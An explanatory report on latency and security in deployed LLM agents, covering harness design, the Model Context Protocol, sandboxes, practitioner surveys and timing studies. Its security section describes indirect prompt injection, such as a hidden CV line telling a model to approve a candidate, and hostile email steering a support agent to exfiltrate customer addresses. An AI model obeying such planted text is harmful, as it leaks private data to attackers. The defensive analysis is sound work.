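# Latency and security as limits on deployed LLM agents, and the restricted environments that contain them

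## How a deployed agent works, and why time and access matter

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text, running in a loop. It chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action until the task is complete. An agent sends the email or edits the file itself, whereas a chatbot produces an answer and leaves a person to decide whether to act on it. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, treat an agent as a software system in which the model selects the actions, while ordinary code manages them, stores the state of the work and connects to outside services.

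Companies already run such systems. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practitioners in 2025 about 86 agents in production or pilot use, and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Time and access limit the jobs a company can give an agent. A single task takes many calls to the model, and each call adds delay. An agent is useful because it can reach mailboxes, databases and the web, but anyone who manages to steer the agent can reach them through it.

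A hypothetical firm that sells coffee grinders uses an LLM agent for customer support. The agent can read the support inbox, look up customer records (names, addresses, past orders), search the web, and draft or send replies. A customer writes that her grinder has not arrived and that she moves house on Friday. To answer well, the agent needs to find her order in the records, check for news of courier delays, and write a polite email. A human clerk would need perhaps ten minutes.

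### Once round the loop

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the loop, executes the model's requests and enforces rules. People use the word loosely, and *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) tries to define it by four conditions: a loop at runtime, an interface to tools, active management of what the model sees, and at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. The last condition matters most for security. A model may not follow an instruction to avoid emailing unknown addresses, but a harness that blocks such emails will do so whatever the model writes.

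To handle the customer's message, the harness first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains standing instructions ("you answer support mail for a grinder company"), a list of tools, and the task, which here is to answer the new message in the inbox. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the tool list in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where each tool has a name, a description in plain English and a specification of its inputs. For instance, the tool that runs commands on the user's computer takes the command, a working directory and a time limit.

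The model reads all this and outputs either a final message, which ends the loop, or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to execute an action. The support agent's first output would be a call to read the new mail. In a weather example from the software developer Willison's *How coding agents work*, the model outputs a short tagged string containing a function name and a city. The harness extracts the string from the text, runs the function and pastes the answer into the next prompt. As Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* puts it, the model can only express the intent to call a tool. The harness has to execute the call, which gives engineers a place to stop a bad action before it happens.

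The harness adds the customer's email to the prompt and calls the model again. The model outputs a request for her record. Over the next three calls, it outputs a request for a web search on courier delays, a tool call that sends the reply, and a closing message that the work is finished. A step is one model call together with any tool calls that follow from it. The grinder case takes five steps, which is not unusual. Bolin notes that a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

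The model retains nothing between calls, so each time the harness has to resend everything so far, including the instructions, the stranger's email, the customer's address, and the search results. By the fifth step the prompt has grown, which adds latency, and it contains both private data and text from unknown authors, which creates a security risk.

### Tokens and the two phases of a model call

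Models work on tokens, integers that stand for words or fragments of text. In Willison's example, the phrase "the cat sat on the", with a trailing space, becomes six tokens. Providers charge by the token, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, including both input and output. The context is whatever is currently in that window. When a long session nears this limit, a harness can compact the history. Codex does this automatically past a set threshold, replacing the accumulated input with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation.

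A model call has two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole input, many tokens in parallel, and stores intermediate results in a cache. In the second, decode, it generates the output one token at a time, each conditioned on everything before it. Engineers time the phases separately. Time to first token is the delay before the first piece of output appears, mostly spent waiting in a queue and processing the input. Time per output token is the delay for each token after that. At 10 milliseconds per token, one user receives 100 tokens per second (*Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space*, a 2026 feasibility study).

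Latency, for an agent, is the time from the user's request to the finished task. Suppose the support agent's model runs at that speed and needs one second to produce its first token (an invented but plausible figure). Three tool calls of 50 tokens each, a reply of 300 and a closing line of 20 take 4.7 seconds to generate. Waiting for the first token in each of these five steps adds five seconds. The total is nearly ten seconds, not counting the time taken by the mail server, the database or the search engine. A chatbot that writes the same reply in one call takes about four. Many current models also generate reasoning text before they act, and a thousand tokens of it would double the agent's total.

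Successive prompts in a session share almost all their text, so the server can reuse its cached results and process only what is new, which *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) calls "append prefill". This works only if the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin describes an early bug in which Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order from one request to the next, so the prefix no longer matched and the server had to redo the work. Changing the available tools or the sandbox settings mid-conversation can have the same effect, so even a simple security measure, such as removing a tool halfway through a task, may add delay.

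Agents also load a server differently from chatbots. *AgentServe* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical session as one long initial input, containing all the instructions and tool descriptions, followed by many short additions and short outputs. In its tests, three agents shared a single graphics card, and token generation stalled whenever one agent's long first input overlapped with another's output. Such a stall is a brief interruption in a chat, but an agent cannot start its next tool call until the current output is complete, so the delay carries into every later step. The tests used small models on local hardware. A large provider has more ways to spread the load, but each step of an agent's work still depends on the one before it.

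Speculative execution is one way around that dependence. The harness starts a predicted action before the model has chosen it, and discards the result if the prediction was wrong. For example, the support agent's harness could fetch the sender's record as soon as her email arrives, because the model nearly always chooses that action.

### A common plug for tools

Developers have to connect an agent to the tools it uses, such as a mail server, a customer database or a search engine. They once wrote separate code for each pairing of application and tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that its makers compare to a USB-C port, replaces much of this work. Claude, ChatGPT and Visual Studio Code all support it. Its maintainers reported in July that its main software kits were being downloaded nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

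The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes three parties. The host is the AI application. Inside it, a client maintains the connection to a server, a program that offers tools or data and may run on the same machine or across the internet. The client asks the server for its list of tools and gets back names, descriptions and input formats. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one catalogue for the model. When the model requests a tool, the client passes the request to the server, which returns a result, often plain text, such as the sentence about the weather in San Francisco in the documentation's example.

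The grinder firm could assemble its support agent in an afternoon using ready-made servers for mail, records and search. But each server is an outside program that can put text into the model's context. The Model Context Protocol specification states that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and that a host should distrust even a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server. It also requires the user's explicit consent before the host invokes any tool. The protocol cannot enforce these principles, so whoever builds the application has to.

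### Instructions and data arrive as the same text

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why text can be dangerous to a model in a way that it isn't to most software. He compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A model has no such separation, because it processes the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one.

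Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the text comes through the user's own prompt and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads. David C's example of indirect injection is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the candidate for interview. For the support agent, any incoming email or any web page it finds in a search could carry such a line.

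Developers do label the parts of a prompt. In OpenAI's interface, each message has a role, and system instructions carry more weight than a user's message. Model makers also train their models to respect the difference. David C considers such measures worthwhile because they make attacks harder, but he thinks it is very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem, because the measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He advises designers to assume that the model can be confused and to ask what the worst outcome would be if an attacker had direct access to its tools. An attacker with the support agent's tools could read customers' addresses and email them anywhere. Transferring private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration, and here it requires only the permissions the agent already has for its job.

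Each tool added to an agent increases the harm it could cause. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber agencies from five countries, describes a scenario similar to the grinder firm's. A company's agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. The company adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier and gives it broad access without much review. An attacker compromises that component, uses it to reach account functions that should have required a fresh check each time, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack doesn't involve a cleverly worded email. An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. For example, a support agent that confuses two customers with the same surname can send one customer's address to the other.

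Researchers measure the danger from deliberate attacks with the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve their goal. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing the setting and how many attempts are allowed. If one malicious email in a hundred works, and the attempts are independent, someone who sends a hundred has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attackers may do better because they learn. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, watches how it responds and revises the attack.

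### Limits outside the model

Nobody can guarantee what the model will do with hostile text, so much of the practical work goes into limiting what it can do. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses the code inside it can reach. Egress control is a rule, enforced outside the model, on what network traffic may leave the sandbox. The rule is often an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations with all others blocked. The grinder firm might let its agent's code contact only the mail server, the customer database and one search provider. Allowlists can also restrict commands and tools.

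A sandbox restricts only what runs inside it. Bolin writes that Codex applies its sandbox to its own command-running tool, while tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A user who sees "sandbox" in the settings could easily assume that it covers those tools too.

Least privilege is the principle that a program gets only the access its task needs. The agencies' example of a violation is an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The support agent needs the record of the customer who wrote in, so a lookup tool that returns only that record is enough, and a search across all customers would give it too much access. For actions that remain risky, the harness can show an approval prompt, which asks a person to permit the action before it runs. The customer may have to wait until that person responds.

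People disagree about how far to take this. The agencies recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would seem to rule out one that reads customer records. David C repeats a rule from an online exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Nearly everything the support agent reads comes from strangers, so if the rule were applied strictly, the agent could look up very little and send almost nothing without a person's help.

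## What builders of deployed agents report about latency and security

Companies that run agents have had to decide how much access to give them and how long users can wait. The most detailed account of these decisions is a study by Pan and colleagues at Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Illinois, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 and ran an online survey from late July to late October.

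The survey received 306 valid responses, and 111 respondents stated what stage their system had reached. The main results cover the 86 who said theirs was in production or in a pilot with a limited group of users. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 14 had agents in full production and six were in final pilots. Fifteen of the teams belonged to late-stage or mature organisations. The agents' jobs included handling insurance claims, answering staff questions about HR, exploring chemical data and moving old code to new software versions.

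Every survey question was optional, so the number of answers varies a lot between results. Sixty people with deployed systems said how many steps their agent takes, 53 said how long it may take, and fewer than 30 answered several of the questions most relevant to this section. Some of the drop is probably because respondents could stop after the core questions, and the questions about latency problems and the data an agent handles came after that point.

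### Minutes are usually fast enough

One core question was about the longest acceptable time from request to finished result. Of the 53 systems, 34% had to finish in under a minute, and 66% could take minutes or longer. Those figures add up to 100%, so the 66% must include the 17% (nine systems) whose teams had set no limit. Some of those teams may not have decided yet, because the option they chose also covered projects in an exploratory phase. The remaining 26 systems in the 66%, about half of all 53, had a stated limit of minutes or more.

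The interviews show that many teams can wait because they compare the agent with a person, who might take hours or days to get round to the task. Interviewees told Pan and colleagues that an agent needing five minutes is still more than ten times faster than handing the job to a colleague, especially where a team is short of staff, as with nurses checking insurance details. Some teams even collect requests and run them hourly or overnight. The grinder firm can also wait when answering email, because a customer who expects a reply the next morning won't notice whether the agent took ten seconds or four minutes.

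Only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. Two of those five build voice agents, which have to keep up with the pace of human conversation. Latency was the main difficulty for both teams, and they were still working continuously to reduce it. Of the other 15 teams, seven had a person review the output without time pressure, five ran their agents in the background, and three did both.

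Twenty-seven people with deployed systems answered a separate question about how much trouble latency was causing relative to their team's own target. Four of them (14.8%) picked the most serious option, which Pan and colleagues describe as a critical deployment blocker. Sixteen (59.3%) called latency a marginal problem but good enough for deployment, and the remaining seven presumably had no complaint.

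"Blocker" is too strong a word for these answers. The full option applied if the team could not deploy without fixing the delay, or if reducing it would be the top priority after deployment. A system already in production can only fit the second case, although a pilot might fit the first. Four out of 27 is also a small count, consistent with a true share anywhere from about 6% to 32% even if the 27 were a random sample of deployed agents.

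These answers may also understate the effect of latency, because teams had often designed around it before they were asked. For example, a team that cut its agent from forty steps to eight to make it fast enough could report that latency was now a marginal issue. The interviewed teams commonly set a hard limit on steps or model calls, and one looked up prebuilt actions for familiar kinds of request so that the model did not have to work them out again. Interviewees also named latency among their reasons for keeping agents to a few steps. In the survey, 28 of 60 deployed agents ran for at most four steps before a person had to step in, and another 13 ran for five to ten, so 68% ran for ten steps or fewer. Runs tend to be longer when prototypes and research systems are included.

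### Private data, tight restrictions

Pan and colleagues conclude that builders treat security as secondary to the quality and correctness of the agent's output. Their interviews support this better than their survey does. In the survey, 29 people with deployed systems ranked five broad categories by importance for development and deployment, and 11 of them put "core technical performance" first. That category combined reliability with scalability and real-time responsiveness, so some of the 11 may have been thinking of latency.

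The ranking had no separate category for security. Defence against manipulation shared a category with testing and connecting to old systems, while privacy was grouped with user trust and regulatory compliance. The study cites the privacy category's rank, fourth of five, as evidence that security is a lesser concern. But a respondent who worried about prompt injection and had no trouble with old databases could not have shown that in the ranking.

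Of 29 deployed systems, 20 (69%) retrieve confidential data, twice as many as retrieve data from public sources such as the web. The option's wording was "non-public, confidential, or otherwise federated data", which could include a company's internal handbook as well as a patient's file. Most of these systems can therefore reach data that an outsider cannot, but the 69% doesn't show how many could leak something really damaging.

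Builders can give these agents private data and still rank security low partly because they keep many of the agents away from outside users. Of 67 deployed systems, 52% mainly served company employees and 40% mainly served outside customers. Interviewed organisations told Pan and colleagues that they restricted agents to internal use because of unsolved reliability and security problems. An employee is less likely than an outsider to attack the company's agent, and a colleague can take over when it goes wrong. Under that policy, the grinder firm could let its agent prepare notes for a clerk but not answer customers.

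The interviewed teams also described four ways of limiting what an agent can do:

- Six teams allowed their agents to read but not to change anything. One such agent investigates faults in running services, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, and engineers carry it out.
- Three teams ran agents in sandboxed or simulated environments. A code migration agent, for example, makes and tests its changes in a copy of the real environment, and the changes go into the real code only after software checks pass.
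- One team built wrapper interfaces around its production tools, so that the agent never touches them directly.
- One team tried to give the agent the same permissions as the person using it. The team still found this difficult, because an agent could get around the settings when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

At most eleven teams used these methods, since some may have used more than one. The other nine may still have been protected, because several restrictions appear elsewhere in the study under other names. In 16 of the 20 cases, the agent followed a structured workflow. An insurance agent, for example, always looked up coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran entirely inside a sandbox. A healthcare team relied on contracts that forbid the model provider from training on its users'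 data. Some companies' security policies prohibited certain external software libraries, so their teams had to write their own.

Security evidently shaped these systems a good deal, regardless of how their builders ranked it. It is less clear how well the restrictions work, because the questionnaire had no questions about attacks or leaks. A builder's lack of concern could mean that the restrictions had held, that nobody had attacked yet, or that an attack or leak had gone unnoticed.

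### The projects that never launched

A survey of deployed agents leaves out every project that latency or security stopped. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their approach favours successful deployments and experienced teams. That is a sensible choice for their main purpose of learning how working agents are built, but the bias matters much more when someone uses the same numbers to argue that latency and security are minor obstacles.

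Some invented figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 teams start building agents, and 30 give up because they need an answer within a second and can't get one. The other 70 launch, and ten of those have serious trouble with latency. A survey of the launched systems would find serious trouble in 14% of them, close to the figure in the real study. Yet latency would have stopped or seriously hampered 40 of the original 100 projects. The same arithmetic applies to security, though a company may abandon an idea because of its security department before anyone writes code.

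Pan and colleagues provide a partial check by including systems at every stage of development. This raised the number of answers about trouble with latency from 27 to 46, and the pattern hardly changed. They take this as a sign that latency is not a primary blocker at any stage. A sceptical reader might give the check little weight, because it adds only 19 systems and a prototype still in development has not failed yet.

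The questionnaire had an option for retired and cancelled systems, but its instructions made respondents less likely to describe them. Anyone who had worked on several agents had to choose either the most familiar one or the one closest to production with the most users, so an engineer with one success and two failures would naturally have described the success.

Recruitment probably skewed the results in the same direction. Pan and colleagues advertised the survey at Berkeley events and a meetup about agents in production, where attendees tend to have deployed one, as well as on LinkedIn, Discord and X. They found interviewees through their professional networks and talks at similar events. The answers are also more than a year old. Interviewees named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced. Teams may now trust agents with longer jobs, which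 would take more time and often need wider access.

### Other evidence from 2026

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about their use of AI in software engineering. The interviews included stalled experiments, and at four of the companies experiments had gone further than anything in production. Data confidentiality was one of four barriers that recurred across the interviews, but latency was not. The other three were giving the model enough context, its weak performance on proprietary material, and the difficulty of verifying unpredictable output.

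This is weak support for the finding that most builders can live with delay. Software engineers can usually leave an agent running while they do something else, so a sample of them would include few people with the voice teams' problem. The interviews matter more for security. Confidentiality rules limited what information could leave a company's premises, and often forced the company to run smaller models on its own machines. Participants found these models less capable than the large cloud models. A company in that position might report poor output quality as its main problem when a security rule had caused it. The concern also differed from prompt injection, because these companies did not want to send their data to an outside provider even if no attacker was involved.

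Official evidence points more strongly to security. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) asked developers, deployers and security researchers for advice on securing agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) reports that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that concerns about these threats are a barrier to adoption.

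*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), written for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reviews more than 80 substantive comments submitted in response to a request about security. The commenters included the security companies CrowdStrike, Okta and Palo Alto Networks, along with AI developers, trade associations, banks and university researchers. People who answer such a request are likely to think security matters, and some of these were security vendors, so the comments can't be used to estimate how many companies have held back an agent for security reasons. They are more useful as evidence about remedies. The most common recommendation was to combine least privilege, isolation and controls while the agent runs, which is close to what the teams interviewed in 2025 were already doing.

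The commenters and the builders may be describing the same risk, the commenters before an agent is restricted and the builders after. A builder who has made an agent read-only and limited it to employees may have little left to worry about, while security is still an obstacle for a company that wants an agent to deal with customers and issue refunds.

People who use agents seem to set roughly the same limits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115. Participants were generally comfortable giving agents limited, low-risk access. They were much more reluctant to allow privileged access, destructive actions, use of sensitive data or anything outside the task they had set. Time pressure was one factor that affected how closely they checked an agent's work, so latency and security are not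 entirely separate in practice. The participants used coding agents, and half of the interviewees worked in Sweden, so the results may not apply to a support desk or a bank.

Surveys by software vendors rank the obstacles to deploying agents differently. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a third of respondents named quality as their main barrier to production, and latency came second with 20%. KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview* adds that small startups named latency as the second barrier, while companies with more than 2,000 employees named security and compliance. Docker's *The State of Agentic AI Report* puts security and complexity at the top. Neither vendor is neutral, since Docker sells software for isolating programs and LangChain sells tools for building agents. Docker also deliberately sampled technical staff likely to be early adopters. The split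 by company size is still plausible, because a large company has more data to lose and more staff who review security and compliance, while a startup whose customers use the agent directly will get complaints when it is slow.

Better evidence would have to come from organisations that tried to deploy an agent and gave up. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has announced workshops covering healthcare, finance and education in *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption*. MeriTalk's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Input on Barriers to AI Adoption* reports that the agency wants examples of both unsuccessful and successful attempts, and the reasons for each.

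## Where an agent's time goes

A faster model speeds up an agent only to the extent that the model causes the wait. For an agent that takes its steps one after another, the total time is a sum:

total time = start-up + the sum over all steps of (time to first token + output tokens ÷ generation speed + tool time + checking time + waiting for a person)

Start-up is the time to create the sandbox and launch the harness. Checking time is the time added by a software guard, such as a second model that reviews each command before it runs. If a step launches several tool calls at once, its tool time is that of the slowest call. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) uses a shorter version of the formula, with only the delay to the first token, the generation time and the tool time.

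Suppose an agent needs ten steps and has no start-up, checks or approvals. In each step, the model takes 1 second to produce its first token and generates 300 tokens at 100 per second, and the tool call takes 2 seconds. Each step lasts 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 seconds, so the task takes 60 seconds. Doubling the generation speed cuts the 3 seconds to 1.5 and the task to 45 seconds, which saves only a quarter of the time. Instant generation would cut the task to 30 seconds, as would finishing it in five steps at the original speed.

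Suppose the agent also needs a fresh container that takes 20 seconds to start, and a clerk takes 100 seconds to notice and approve the last action. The task now takes three minutes, and the faster model saves 8% of that time.

These figures are invented, but the model calls are about the right length. *Held While Waiting* (2026) recorded a median of 4.23 seconds for 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, with output lengths set by the researchers. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from 43 developers' everyday use of the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. It estimated that Codex took 3.1 seconds per step to produce its first token and then generated about 61 tokens per second. At that speed, its median output of 184 tokens takes another 3 seconds. About half of such a call passes before any output appears, and faster generation can't shorten that wait.

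### Five measurements

Several groups measured in 2026 how an agent's time divides between the model and everything else. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code on software engineering tasks, each in its own container, with one model in the cloud and another on a local graphics card. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) also used Claude Code, but with two open models and five benchmarks ranging from data analysis to web research. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) built a measuring framework called Aries and tested three other harnesses on 20 tasks from each of three benchmarks.

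*AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) tested ten agent frameworks on the same 11 coding tasks, with every framework calling DeepSeek's remote service. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covered the widest range, with ten applications including document search, web browsing, coding and automated machine learning research.

| Study | Time in the model | Time in tools | Other time |
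|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 40–45% | 13–24% | start-up, 31–48% |
| Yuan and colleagues | 71–98% | 2–29% | not counted |
| Park and colleagues | the remainder | 13–48% | harness, up to 9% |
| Hong | about 47–78% | about 22–43% | planning and retries, small |
| Chang and colleagues | largest share in about half of the applications | up to 90% | varies |

The ten applications took from seconds to several hours to run. The experiments the research agent launched took 90% of its time, and the virtual desktop took over 70% of the time in an agent that operates a desktop. Chang and colleagues write that such parts dominate agent execution in general, but by their own count this is true of only five of the ten applications. Park and colleagues also write that delays outside the model "frequently dominate", although tools never took up half of the time in their averages.

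### Why the shares differ

Start-up explains much of the gap between the two studies that used Claude Code. Zheng and colleagues included the time to prepare each container, whereas Yuan and colleagues counted only model and tool time. The container images in the first study were large, between 2.9 and 17.3 gigabytes, and most of the start-up time was spent adjusting file ownership inside them. This took well over a minute in an average run, not counting the time to download the image.

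Once the agent was working, the cloud model took about 80% of the time on average, and the local model took 65%. These shares are much closer to what Yuan and colleagues found. A company that keeps containers ready would avoid most of the start-up time, while one that downloads a new image for every task would spend longer on it.

The kind of task matters at least as much. *JS²* (2026) found that the model took 99.87% of the time on short programming exercises, because running a few lines of generated code takes almost no time. On questions that needed a web search, the model took between 60% and 72%. Yuan and colleagues found that the model's share was highest, at 96–98%, on DABStep, a set of data analysis tasks. Tools took the most time on GAIA, a set of general assistant questions, where the agents fetched many web pages.

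Chang and colleagues ran one agent, Claude Code, on six kinds of request to test how the task affects where the time goes. The model took up to 90% of the time on requests about films or databases, while tools took up to 84% on requests involving maps or a wiki.

Even on the same questions, whether the model or the tool takes most of the time can depend on which tool the agent uses. *JS²* measured 72% of the time in the model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) used HotpotQA and a similar set with a search tool that ran on the local machine, and the tool took 62% of the time.

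Some studies don't use real tools. *Held While Waiting* used two public web addresses in place of tools, with a median response time of 0.97 seconds, and the scheduling study simulated its tools with preset latencies. In such studies, the share of time spent on tools mostly reflects the researchers' assumptions.

A high tool share can also mean that the model is fast. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) timed agents that write and run code under a time limit. Tools took 70% of the time with a small Qwen model that generated 127 tokens per second, and 55% with a much larger one that generated 70. The tools needed roughly 5 to 6 seconds per step in both cases, so most of the difference came from the model. Chang and colleagues saw the same effect in a research agent when they replaced the model that wrote and summarised its reports with a slower one. The model's share rose from 38% to 49%,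 and the total time rose from 10 to 14 hours.

The harness affects how an agent spends its time. In Hong's comparison, which kept the tasks and model service the same, waiting for the model took about 47% of the time in one harness and 78% in another. Results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, vary about as much. Tools took at most 17.6% of the time in tests by Yuan and colleagues, 40% in *TomasuLLM* (2026), and up to 48% in tests by Park and colleagues. These studies used different harnesses and different models, so the three figures don't show how much each contributed.

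Finally, agents that share hardware wait for one another. *Metal Sandbox* (2026) ran 16 coding sessions on four computers. The average session lasted 45.1 minutes, including 21.0 minutes of waiting for tools to start. A timer that runs from the request to the result would hide this wait by counting it as tool time.

Requests to the model can also wait in queues. *JS²* found that as more requests arrived at once, queueing overtook generation as the main delay. Yuan and colleagues found that heavy load also slowed generation itself. When they raised the number of agents running at once from 15 to 20, the server ran out of room for cached text. The share of input it could reuse fell from 99% to 17%, and each request's generation speed dropped from 30 tokens per second to 17.

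### Why an average misleads

The average request in the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected took 4.3 minutes, but the median was 38 seconds. The average is a poor estimate of how long most users wait because a few very long requests pull it up. The slowest 1% took at least 44 minutes.

In the same logs, the median request had 29 seconds of generation and 0.3 seconds of tool time, so the typical user waited almost entirely for the model. But when Zhu and colleagues added up the time across all requests, tools accounted for about 60% of it. Tool calls longer than a minute made up only 4% of calls but 85% of total tool time. A faster model would therefore help the typical request, while reducing the worst delays requires work on a small number of slow tool calls.

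Such long tails arise partly because one tool can do very different jobs. In one coding run that Chang and colleagues examined, the same sandbox handled both the slowest command, a software package installation, and the fastest, a small text edit. The installation took 171 times as long as the edit.

The time an agent takes also varies from run to run. Zheng and colleagues gave the same agent one task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds, producing a different solution each time. A single timing is therefore weak evidence that a change has made an agent faster.

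The harness occasionally compacts a long history into a summary, which can cause a long delay. Chang and colleagues analysed a day of traffic from a coding agent in production, with 35,037 sessions. Compaction took 156 seconds on average, and at least 775 seconds in the slowest 1% of cases.

### Overhead and waiting for people

For most tool calls, Codex records both the full time from the model's request to the result and the running time that the tool reports. Zhu and colleagues compared the two for 253,391 calls, which took 418 hours in total. Overhead, the time outside the tool's reported running time, made up 18.6% of that total. The median overhead per call was 0.13 seconds, but the 99th percentile was about 10 seconds.

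Most of the overhead came from a tenth of the calls. The other nine-tenths had at most 0.24 seconds of overhead each, or no more than about 15 hours in total, so that tenth must account for at least 62 of the 78 hours.

Long tasks are fairly likely to include at least one of these rare delays. In the logs, one request in ten made at least 30 tool calls. If each call has an independent 1% chance of a delay of 10 seconds or more, a request with 30 calls has a 26% chance of at least one.

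The overhead could include starting a shell, scheduling the work, returning the output or waiting for approval. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals cause much of the tail, because the command-running tool accounts for 64 of the 78 hours and its calls are more likely to need permission. The logs don't separate these causes, though, and Claude Code's logs lack the timings needed for the same comparison.

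People account for far more time when whole sessions are measured. In these logs, 92% of the time was spent waiting for the user's next message, mostly in sessions left open for hours or days. This wait isn't latency as defined here, because the agent had already finished what the user asked for.

In the production traffic studied by Chang and colleagues, the median session was active for only 20% of its lifetime, and most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes. These pauses include both approvals in the middle of a task and breaks between tasks, so they don't show how long an approval takes. But even a one-minute wait would double the time of the ten-step task above.

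None of the five breakdowns lists time spent on checks separately. The production sessions included 2,684 extra model calls for safety reviews and for detecting agents stuck in a loop, or about one for every 13 sessions. These calls can't have added much time, but checking every action could.

### Agents that use a screen

Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A company might use one when a program has no API. These agents can be very slow because a click that takes a person a moment may take the agent several model calls.

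Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) report in *OSWorld-Human* that one agent in 2025 took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. They estimate that this should take a person with basic computer skills less than 30 seconds. They timed two leading agents of that period, Agent S2 and GTA1, on 39 tasks.

Agent S2 spent 53% of its time on planning and 34% on reflection, a model call that checks whether the last action worked. GTA1 spent 75% on planning and 23% on judging, in which a model picks one of several candidate plans. Taking screenshots and performing clicks took less than 4% of the time in either agent.

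Later steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the harness kept adding screenshots and earlier plans to the prompt. Processing the input took most of the time in these calls. Abhyankar and colleagues suggest caching as one remedy for the growing delay. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the server could reuse nearly all of the earlier input, so generation took 91% to 98.6% of the model's time.

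They also report that the best agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. They derive this range from the drop in the best agent's score after a correction for efficiency. The score fell from 41.4% of tasks completed to 15.6%, which gives the factor of 2.7. The factor of 4.3 comes from a stricter standard that counts several actions as one step if a person could do them all from the same screenshot. The correction also penalises steps wasted on failed tasks, so the excess on completed tasks may be a good deal smaller.

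In *ComponentBench*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) built 2,910 short exercises with parts of web pages, such as date pickers, sliders and tables, and compared agents' times on them with a person's. The person took 4.8 seconds per exercise on average. They tested seven models, most of them with several ways of seeing and controlling the page.

On the tasks they solved, agents took between 3.6 and 21.5 times as long as the person. GPT-5.4 mini with numbered labels drawn on the screenshot was the quickest, taking 14.2 seconds to the person's 3.9. GPT-5 mini with plain screenshots was the slowest, taking 71.8 seconds to the person's 3.3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, took 9.5 times as long as the person on a harder set of 912 tasks and solved 65% of them.

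Most of the gap on these short tasks comes from each step being much slower, since the agent has to wait for a model call where a person moves the mouse. When agents had numbered labels or a text description of the page's elements, the median run used the same number of steps as the person.

The comparison somewhat favours the person, who did every task twice and kept the shorter attempt. But two other people took about as long on a sample of the tasks, so the gap is unlikely to be due to the first person being unusually quick.

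## Ways to make agents respond faster

The ten-step task in the previous section took 60 seconds: 10 waiting for first tokens, 30 generating text and 20 running tools. A developer can shorten one of these parts, remove whole steps, or run two parts at once. The agent can also run in the background, as it did for eight of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. The task then takes just as long, but nobody has to wait for it. This works less well if the agent needs user input partway through, because its question may go unanswered until the user next checks.

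### Fewer steps

The crudest method is a hard limit on steps, after which the harness stops the agent or passes the task to a person. This saves time mostly by cutting short runs that were going wrong. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that operate a computer through its screen. Failed runs were 2.8 times as long as successful ones with one model and 2.5 times as long with another, and they contained more repeated actions.

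A step limit shortens only the runs that would exceed it, so it reduces the longest waits but not typical ones. Because hard tasks need more steps, a tight limit will also stop some runs that would have succeeded.

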